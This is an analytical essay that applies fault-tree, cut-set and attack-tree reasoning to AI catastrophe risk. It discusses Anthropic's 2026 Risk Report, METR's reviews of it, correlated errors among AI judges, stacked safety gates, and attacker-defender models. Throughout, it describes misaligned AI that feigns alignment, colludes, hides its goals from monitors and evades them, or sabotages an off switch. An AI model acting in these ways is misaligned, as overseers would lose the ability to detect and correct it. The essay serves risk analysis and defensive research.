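Some of these path sets require more than their names suggest. Alignment has to hold for every extremely powerful system, including one that a terrorist has retrained. Oversight has to work for thousands of years, because Cappelen and colleagues ask whether humanity will survive that long. Keeping the total risk below 10% over 2,000 years would require an average annual risk below about 1 in 19,000, if the years are independent. WASH-1400 estimated a similar annual risk of meltdown for one reactor.

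They doubt that oversight can be so reliable, because it depends on fallible "bottlenecks" such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. If powerful misaligned systems already exist, the other three layers have failed, so a bottleneck with no backup becomes a single point of failure. They also expect new AI abilities to outpace safety methods sometimes, even if safety is usually ahead.

The layers can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that would have destroyed a small city if a safety measure had not stopped it. Without a disaster to prompt a ban, AI development continues, and a later system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. An early failure would have made the world safer, so the system is not coherent and ordinary cut sets can't describe it. It is unclear how often accidents lead to bans, since the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development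 of airships but cars remain legal despite killing over a million people a year.

### From survival stories to probabilities

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that the four layers fail. Each probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the layers need not be independent. They do this for several imaginary people, whose estimates of each layer's chance of success appear below.

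| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to succeed as the pessimist does. Multiplied over four layers, this makes their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Someone who gives every layer the same chance of success must put that chance at 68% to estimate the risk at 1%, and at 82% to estimate it at 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories.

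The calculation shows what a person's opinions imply, but provides no evidence for them. It is also easy to forget that the probabilities are conditional. The one for oversight must be the chance that it succeeds against extremely powerful systems with destructive goals, and a good record with today's models is weak evidence of that.

### When limited capability is the main protection

The *Risk Report* (2026) published in August by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how much can depend on one layer. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its other measures would prevent catastrophic harm. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the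 company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave much less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

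We can treat Anthropic's three claims as a cut set of order three: a model has strong hidden capabilities, it is severely misaligned, and the other measures fail. As an invented example, suppose the first has a probability of 0.02, the second 0.05 given the first, and the third 0.3 given both. The risk is then 0.0003. If strong hidden capabilities become certain, the risk rises fiftyfold to 0.015. A still more capable model might also be better at hiding its goals and evading its monitors. If that raised the other two probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the risk would be 0.16.

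Without the capability limit, monitoring and restriction are the main barriers between undetected misalignment and disaster. Anthropic's measures include automated monitoring, isolated environments for training and testing, reviews of code changes, and security to stop anyone from copying the model. Some of the monitoring happens after the model has acted, which may be soon enough to undo a bad code change but not to prevent irreversible harm. Outside the company, other developers, governments and the practical difficulty of taking over the world are further barriers.

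The capability limit may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. There is also no settled way to find out whether the alignment layer would hold. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that companies report alignment test results, but that their models may simply have learned to do well on the tests.

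The blog post reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help protect against chemical and biological misuse. Until then, the gap was a latent failure, meaning one that has happened but has not been detected. No catastrophe is known to have resulted, so the gap was evidently not enough to cause one by itself during those months. But this is weak evidence of what would happen if a capable attacker found a similar gap in a stronger model.

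### Which candidates are single events

Most of the candidates belong to larger cut sets whose other members the arguments leave unstated or treat as certain.

| Candidate | What else has to be true | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI with an overwhelming lead | No existing safety layer can stop a system so powerful | Yes |
| Misaligned AI with a small lead | Monitoring, shutdown and rivals all fail | No |
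| One country breaks a ban | It can build the system, which is misaligned or misused, and nobody stops it | No |
| A recipe for ruin | Somebody uses it, has the materials and gets past the defences | Only if the materials are uncontrollable and the harm is too fast to stop |
| A final shock | Earlier damage has left society too weak to recover | No |

Even the first row depends on what the analyst takes as given. A strict list would contain two events, "somebody builds an AI with an overwhelming lead" and "its goals are dangerous". Similarly, a power failure matters only if the computer with two processors is in use. Once such an AI is running, dangerous goals are a single point of failure.

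Nobody has shown that one system could gain such a lead, and METR's assessment suggests that the models of July 2026 did not have one. The assessment also gives little reason to think that the remaining layers would stop a system with such a lead.

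## Whether AI safety layers fail together

Unless one AI system gains an overwhelming lead, a catastrophe requires several safety layers to fail. How likely that is depends on whether the same conditions would make them all fail.

Engineers call the use of several safety layers "defence in depth". The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* accepts that all current techniques for managing AI risk are flawed, but argues that layering them can offer much stronger protection. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans to prevent misuse.

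In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that safety layers, like redundant pumps, help less when they share causes of failure. Ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time have a 1 in 10 billion chance of all failing. If the ten always failed together, they would all fail 10% of the time, and a single layer that failed 1% of the time would be safer.

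### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design:

- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):** people rate a model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF):** another AI does the rating, using rules that people have written.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor labels the examples from which a stronger model learns.
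- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then alter it.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains things and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.

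Dung and Mai then ask which of seven failure modes could affect each technique. In their table, "yes" means the technique may fail under that condition, and a question mark means they are unsure.

| Failure mode | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the technique's costs | no | no | no | ? | no | yes | yes |
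| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| AI pretends to be aligned from early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | ? | no |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in general | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
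| Alignment training generalises dangerously to new situations | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Dung and Mai's table is easy to turn into a fault tree, though they don't use fault trees themselves. The top event is that every technique the developer uses has failed. We assume for now that a failure mode always defeats the techniques marked "yes".

A developer who uses RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training has five single points of failure, because five failure modes affect all three. Collusion defeats RLAIF and weak-to-strong training but not RLHF, and anything that defeats RLHF also defeats the other two. The three techniques together therefore have the same minimal cut sets as RLHF alone. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to all three techniques relying on the same standard training process.

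Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Let J stand for a jump in capability, C for collusion, M for misbehaviour caused by narrow training, H for work that is hard to check, D for early deception and G for dangerous generalisation. Debate fails if J, C, M, H or G occurs, and representation engineering fails if D or G occurs. Both fail if

(J + C + M + H + G)·(D + G) = G + D·J + D·C + D·M + D·H.

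Dangerous generalisation is the only single point of failure. The other four minimal cut sets are pairs, and each contains early deception. If the question mark over debate's cost became a "yes", there would be a fifth pair.

The same method works for any combination. This table counts question marks as "no".

| Techniques used together | Sets of order one | Sets of order two | Sets of order three |
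|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Scientist AI and representation engineering | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All seven | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Two conditions together could leave a developer with no working technique, even one who planned to use all seven. If nobody will pay for the expensive techniques, Scientist AI and amplification won't be used, and if dangerous generalisation occurs, the other five will fail. It may also be impossible to combine all seven. Scientist AI, for example, needs a different design from today's models, and Dung and Mai say that only some of the techniques fit easily into the standard training process.

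### How far to trust these cut sets

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing, but does not necessarily fail, so a shared failure mode is only a possible single point of failure. It can still greatly raise the chance that all the techniques fail together. Suppose three techniques can fail only if AI capabilities jump suddenly, which has a probability of 0.1, and each then fails half the time, independently of the others. Each technique has an overall failure probability of 0.05. An analyst who treated the three as independent would put the chance that all of them fail at 0.05³, or 0.000125. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5³ = 0.0125, a hundred times higher, even though at least one technique still works in seven out of eight jumps on average.

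The table's entries are also judgments, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory, and some conflict with the text. Dung and Mai write that amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it safe from both. They also call a jump in capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there. If the text is right, the number of pairs that defeat all seven techniques rises from one to three. The results for the three feedback techniques and for debate with representation engineering stay the same.

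Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, testing before release and government controls. A real developer would have some of these layers, and they may fail for different reasons. The table is therefore better evidence that the three common training techniques are poor backups for one another than that AI safety as a whole has five single points of failure.

### Shared mistakes

Many safety layers use one AI model to check another, so a blind spot that most models share could weaken several layers at once. Researchers have looked for such blind spots by comparing the mistakes models make on tests.

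*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

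Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups, and harder questions explained little of the trend. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

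An AND gate depends on how often two models are wrong at the same time. Agreement on the wrong answer does not show this, but later studies measured it directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

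Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r],

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, much as adding pumps cannot remove a cause of failure that they all share.

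The newest models still seem to make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each model was right 91–93% of the time when choosing the better of two responses, but they made joint errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and 0.60 on a safety dataset. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07, so adding a small open model provides more independent evidence than adding another leading one. But the small models are much less accurate, and a vote among eleven models of both kinds was right slightly less often than a vote among the three leading ones.

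Combining different models can still be worthwhile. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on AI-written software in which combining models made their failures less correlated, though reliability improved by less than half of what would be expected if the failures were independent.

### Why test errors are indirect evidence

Results about voting can make a stack of safety layers look weaker than it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote can go wrong once eight of the 15 models are wrong, whereas a stack in which any layer can block an action fails only if every layer misses the danger. However, letting any layer block an action causes more false alarms.

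Mistakes in the answer key can have the opposite effect and make models look more alike than they are, because every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error. This matters most for accurate models. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were marked wrong about 8% of the time, so if 3% of the reference answers were mistaken, more than a third of those errors could come from the answer key rather than a shared blind spot. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the answer key had little effect, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, which were wrong on more than a third of the items.

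Answering a test question is also very different from acting as a safeguard. Two models that misread the same sentence may not both overlook a plan to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Some layers, such as isolated computers and human approval, do not depend on a model's answers. But ordinary test questions don't include an AI trying to deceive its overseers, and layers that seem independent on those questions might all fail against such an AI.

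Goel and colleagues mention a case that concerns safeguards more directly. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, to complement training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Later work found that the two methods had much the same effect on a model, so unlearning may add less protection than its name suggests.

### A test of stacked safeguards

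*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring directly whether AI safety layers fail together. Some AI agents can delete databases or publish passwords, so developers add gates that check each action before it happens. Yang tested one gate that uses 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in an action's text, and four gates that use AI models as judges. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 were dangerous enough that a gate should have blocked them.

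| Gates used together | Dangerous actions each gate misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules miss more actions than the second judge does, but they are a much better backup for the first judge. Each judge misses about half of the actions that the other misses, which corresponds to a beta factor of roughly 0.5.

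A gate's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule gate, which cut the gate's own misses by a fifth if requests for human review count as misses. The pack caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, caught a few that the judges had missed.

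These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because their developers had tuned or patched the rules using 930 of the 1,119 actions. On the remaining 189, which came from elsewhere, the rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions, and their failures were only about midway between fully shared with the judges' failures and independent of them. Also, nobody in the experiment was trying to get past two gates at once.

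Yang could not establish why the judges failed together. Depending on the method, 32–62% of the overlap came from some actions being hard for any judge to assess, and the rest may have come from similarities between the models. The chance that both judges miss a dangerous action is the same either way, but the remedy differs. Using a different model might fix a shared blind spot, but if no judge can assess an action from its text, the judges need another source of information.

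### A loss-of-control model with independent barriers

Models of AI catastrophe often leave out such overlap. One example is the model in *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, a preprint posted in June 2026. It uses a bowtie diagram, with the top event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the top event, and those on the right to limit the harm.

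The top event is that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The model has six threats: runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, deceptive alignment, permanent lock-in of the wrong values, sabotage of the off switch, and malicious use. Malicious use has two preventive barriers and each of the others has three. A threat causes the top event only if all its barriers fail, so the model has five minimal cut sets of order four and one of order three.

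For deceptive alignment, for example, the central estimates are 0.2 for the threat, 0.6 for the failure of training an AI to accept correction, 0.5 for the failure of monitoring, and 0.45 for the failure of other alignment techniques. Multiplying them gives 0.027. The model adds the results for the six threats, and its median estimate of the total risk is 12.8%.

The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. This is hard to believe for deception, since an AI that can hide its goals from its trainers may be able to hide them from its monitors too. If all three barriers failed whenever the most reliable one did, the probability for this threat would be 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09, more than three times as high as the estimate that assumes independence.

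To illustrate the effect on the total with round numbers, suppose there are six independent threats. Each has probability 0.2 and faces three barriers, and each barrier fails with probability 0.5.

| How the three barriers fail | All three fail, given the threat | Threat occurs and all three fail | Control is lost through at least one threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.125 | 0.025 | 14% |
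| A shared cause with probability 0.25 defeats all three, and otherwise they fail independently | 0.28 | 0.056 | 29% |
| Always together | 0.5 | 0.1 | 47% |

Each barrier has the same reliability in all three rows, so the dependence alone more than triples the risk. Similarly, the preprint's own central estimates add up to about 12% if the barriers are independent and 38% if the failures of the barriers against each threat overlap as much as possible.

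Some barriers also protect against more than one threat. Limits on computing power and model size protect against self-improvement, power-seeking and sabotage of the off switch. If these limits were certain to fail, the total would rise from about 12% to 21%, even if every other barrier were independent. No other barrier's failure would raise the total as much, but the preprint's sensitivity analysis doesn't test these limits.

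### Why the interval is so narrow

The preprint gives a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%, which is narrow for a forecast of an unprecedented event over more than four decades. A program calculated it by drawing each threat and barrier probability at random from a range, working out the total, and repeating this 1,000 times. Because the program drew each input independently, high values for some inputs largely cancelled out low values for others, which narrowed the interval.

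Real errors may not cancel, because experts who are too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about the rest for the same reason. Setting every input to the top of its range gives a total of about 30%, and setting every input to the bottom gives about 4%. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, changing only the six threat probabilities together moves the total to 8.2% or 17.9%, which is already outside the interval. Many of the ranges are inferred from publications that contain no such figure.

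The interval therefore describes how much the result varies, assuming that the ranges are right, the inputs are unrelated and the barriers are independent. More repetitions would make the calculation smoother but would not test these assumptions. The simulation never includes linked failures, although the preprint acknowledges that they could raise the risk.

The model also treats the barriers on the right of the diagram as independent. A further problem is that the preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and takes this as a sign that the barriers would usually limit the harm. Its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central estimates give about 14, which is off the scale because the model adds six consequences that can occur together. The low score mostly reflects the estimate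 that control will probably not be lost, and is not evidence that people could contain the damage if it were.

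## How a deliberate attacker changes the calculation

Models of safety layers usually treat failures as chance events, even when they allow for a shared cause. An attacker instead looks for a cut set within reach and causes the failures in it, so the analyst has to do a different calculation with the same minimal cut sets.

### The likeliest set and the cheapest set

Suppose a system has two minimal cut sets, {A} and {B, C}, and the three events occur independently. A has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and B and C each have a probability of 0.01. An attacker needs 10 units of some resource, such as money, time or effort, to cause A, and 50 units each to cause B and C.

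| Minimal cut set | Probability of occurring by chance | Share of the random risk | Cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 10 |
| {B, C} | 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 100 |

An analyst of random failures adds up the probabilities of the sets and ranks {B, C} a hundred times higher than {A}. If the software discards every set below 10⁻⁵, {A} disappears from the list and the total hardly changes. But {A} is the set that an attacker would choose. If p(e) is the probability of an event and c(e) is its cost, the two calculations are

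random failure: Σ over all cut sets C of [product of p(e) for e in C]

attack: minimum over all cut sets C of [sum of c(e) for e in C].

Leaving a small term out of a sum does little harm, but a minimum can depend entirely on one set.

A deliberate attacker also changes which repair is best. Making B impossible removes 99% of the random risk, but the cheapest attack still costs 10. That cost rises to 100 if A is made impossible instead, though this removes only 1% of the random risk.

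Attackers can also exploit random failures. Suppose the owner protects A so well that causing it now costs 1,000. The cheapest attack then normally costs 100, but B is out of action 1% of the time, or three to four days a year, and an attacker who can tell when that happens only has to pay 50 for C. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes attackers who act only when their chance of success on the day reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets a high threshold, waits longer and succeeds more often, so the success rate depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defences.

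### Attack trees

Security engineers often set out an attacker's options in an attack tree, a method the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The top event is the attacker's goal, and the basic events are the attacker's actions. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) puts attack trees in the same category as fault trees, and the AND and OR gates work the same way.

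An analyst can quickly find the cheapest attack by working up the tree. The cost of an OR gate is the cost of its cheapest input, because the attacker needs only one. The cost of an AND gate is the sum of its inputs' costs.

This shortcut can go wrong if an event appears in more than one branch. In the plant with two cooling lines, suppose it costs 20 to disable each valve, 30 to disable the shared power supply, and 50 to disable anything else. The cheapest way to stop each line is to disable its valve, so the shortcut gives 20 + 20 = 40 for stopping both. But disabling the power supply stops both lines for 30. The shortcut misses this because it considers each line separately, and the valve is the cheaper target for each.

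The plant's binary decision diagram gives the right answer. If each "yes" costs as much as the event and each "no" is free, the cheapest route to 1 follows the "no" branches until it reaches the power supply, and costs 30. For trees too large for this, analysts can use an optimisation solver. Barrère and Hankin's MaxSAT method, for example, finds the most probable cut set. Maximising a product of probabilities is the same as minimising the sum of their negative logarithms, so if the analyst replaces those logarithms with costs, the same kind of solver will find the cheapest set without listing the others or discarding any as improbable.

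The costs are estimates too, and they differ between attackers. An employee with a key may be able to cause B for 1 unit, while an outsider would have to pay 50, so an analyst should repeat the calculation for each kind of attacker. The analyst also can't tell from the cheapest set whether anyone wants to attack.

### Many attempts at an unlikely success

Suppose three safety layers all fail together on one occasion in a million. If dangerous occasions arise by chance 100 times a year, we would expect the layers to fail together about once in 10,000 years. An attacker who can create such occasions may not have to wait so long. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

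1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−nq).

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success, if q is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed much faster. Suppose each of the three layers fails independently on one attempt in 100, so that all three again fail together on one attempt in a million. The layers might resemble a lock with three dials of 100 positions each. Someone who spins all three dials at random needs a million attempts on average to open it. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, that person can solve one dial at a time, in about 300 attempts.

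The calculation depends on what "one in a million" means. It might mean that the layers let through one attempt in a million, in which case an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. It might also mean that the analyst sees only a one-in-a-million chance that the system has a weakness. If it has none, every attempt will fail, so the overall chance of success is never more than one in a million, however many attempts the attacker makes.

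Persistence is also less useful if failed attempts are risky. Suppose each failure gives the defenders a 1% chance of catching the attacker. The chance of ever succeeding is then about 0.000001 ÷ (0.000001 + 0.01), or 1 in 10,000, even with no limit on attempts. By comparison, a fourth independent layer that fails 10% of the time would still leave an undetected attacker with about a 10% chance of success over a million attempts.

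### Defences that the attacker can see

When a defender makes one attack more expensive, the attacker may switch to another. In the example with {A} and {B, C}, suppose each unit the defender spends on an event adds one unit to the cost of causing it. Spending 90 units on A raises the cost of the cheapest attack from 10 to 100. Spending more on A alone would achieve nothing, because the attacker would switch to {B, C}. From then on, the defender has to spend two units, one on each set, to raise the cost of the cheapest attack by one.

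Defender–attacker models do this calculation for larger problems. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended them in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review of how the department ranked biological threats. The chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes a model with three stages. The defender chooses a set of investments d, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with a response m. The aim is to find

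min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigated(d, a, m)].

The order of the stages matters because the response depends on earlier spending. For instance, a government can hand out vaccine after an attack only if it has already bought some.

The defender uses the model to prepare for the worst attack within the attacker's means. The chapter describes this approach as very conservative but good management. The model assumes that the attacker wants to maximize whatever damage the defender wants to avoid. If the attacker has some other aim, the damage should be no worse than the model predicts, but the defender may have spent money guarding against an attack that nobody wanted to carry out.

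An optimisation program can't find a cut set that the analyst has left out. The chapter also recommends red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. This is a fairly cheap way to find out what the defenders have overlooked, but it does not show how to divide a budget between defences.

### What guards must protect in a nuclear plant

Early nuclear risk studies left sabotage out, and the Reactor Safety Study did not count it in its totals. About 90 organisations and individuals commented on the study's draft, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists sabotage among the main topics they raised.

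Security analysts found that they could use fault trees without the frequencies. *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (Varnado and Ortiz, 1979) used them to work out which parts of a nuclear facility need protection from saboteurs. *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reports that analysts had drawn sabotage fault trees for about 30 US plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency still issues guidance on the subject, most recently *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024).

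*A Systematic Method for Identifying Vital Areas at Complex Nuclear Facilities* (2005), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes how to use a plant's safety studies to draw a fault tree of the acts of sabotage that could release dangerous amounts of radiation. The analyst then links each act to the area where someone could carry it out, so that the minimal cut sets are the combinations of areas a saboteur would have to reach. Negating the tree, which swaps its AND and OR gates, gives the minimal path sets. Each of these is a smallest group of areas that would prevent the release if guards kept saboteurs out of all of them.

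Suppose the two-pump plant has the control signal's equipment in room 1, the first pump in room 2 and the second in room 3.

| Layout | What a saboteur must reach | What guards must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps in separate rooms | Room 1, or both rooms 2 and 3 | Rooms 1 and 2, or rooms 1 and 3 |
| Both pumps in room 2 | Room 1, or room 2 | Rooms 1 and 2 |

If the pumps are in separate rooms, the owner can choose between two path sets, and might prefer the one that costs less to guard or interferes less with maintenance. The rooms in the chosen set are the vital areas. If the pumps share a room, the owner has no choice, because a saboteur who reaches that room can disable both. The room is then a single point of failure, even though neither pump is.

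A path set prevents the top event only if the protected equipment also works. Suppose guards protect rooms 1 and 2, and a saboteur disables the second pump in room 3. The plant now depends on the first pump and the control signal, and there is about a 2% chance that one of them will randomly fail when the plant needs cooling.

In another respect, the analysis is too cautious. Cohn, Sandt and colleagues, in *A Dynamic, Integrated Approach to Vital Area Identification*, point out that security analysts assume sabotage of any vital area will lead almost immediately to core damage. But a saboteur who gets into room 2 disables only the first pump, and the second can still cool the plant. The assumption also leaves out anything the operators could do in the meantime.

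### The dispute over terrorism probabilities

Vital-area analysis doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is. A government dividing its money between many threats may want one, but risk analysts have argued about whether such an estimate is possible.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents, using an event tree that ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack through to the consequences. Experts supplied a probability for each step, including the terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and where. The National Research Council objected that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims, so the analysis should calculate the probabilities of their choices rather than take them as inputs. The Council also found mathematical mistakes and unnecessary complexity, and advised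 the department not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems.

In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), five members of the Council's committee imagine using the department's method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given a small probability to the World Trade Center as the target and another small probability to planes as the weapon. Analysts would then have multiplied the two and dismissed the risk as insignificant.

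The example is less damaging than it looks because, as with the scenarios in PRA for AI, splitting a danger into many narrow combinations makes each one improbable without changing the total probability. It would be a mistake to judge each combination of target and weapon separately, or to treat the attacker's choices of target and weapon as independent.

Ezell and colleagues defended the use of probabilities. They start from a common formula:

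Risk = P(attack) × P(success, if there is an attack) × consequences.

They accept that the probability of attack is the hardest part to estimate, but argue that intelligence analysts already make such judgments and that expressing them in words is worse than using numbers. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. The State Department had thought the phrase meant much lower odds, and Kent found that his own colleagues had meant anything from 20 to 80%.

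To account for adaptation, they propose estimating the probabilities for the current defences and reassessing them when the defences change. They argue that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows, so there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems in this respect. They add that terrorists may not notice a new defence, or may not change their plans because of it.

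Brown and Cox, who had both sat on the National Research Council's committee, replied that terrorism differs fundamentally from earthquakes because terrorists can change their plans in response to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and terrorists who know the ranking choose the middle one. They avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two because they seem too hard. The attacks that the experts ranked as most likely then have no chance of happening. If the terrorists instead trust the ranking and choose the attack at the top, the experts' prediction will be correct even if they ranked the attacks at random.

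Past records can mislead as well. Brown and Cox invent some data on two types of attack, here called X and Y:

| Attackers | Type X attacks that succeeded | Type Y attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type Y attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type X attacks, whether the attackers are elite or ordinary. Their overall success rate is low only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all of them. A defender who sees only the bottom row would strengthen the defences against type X, and if that pushed the elite attackers towards type Y, more attacks would succeed.

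Their main example concerns what an attacker can find out. An attacker can carry out one of two plans, and both sides know that one has a 30% chance of success and the other 60%. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence against it. The defender can reduce that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. The attacker wants only to succeed, so the obvious prediction is the 60% plan. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. Brown and Cox's figures give the following expected numbers of deaths, if an attacker who learns that both plans would work chooses the 30% plan:

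| Defence | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate the 60% plan | Attacker can investigate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against the 30% plan | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Strong against the 60% plan | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Defending against the 60% plan is best only if the attacker can't investigate. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad, which here means moderate protection against both plans. But this doubles the expected deaths if the attacker turns out to know no more than the defender.

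They also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker will then sometimes give up. That is true of the number of attacks, but not of deaths. The chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but every attack now succeeds, whereas only 60% did before. Expected deaths rise from 60,000 to 144,000, even with the best defence.

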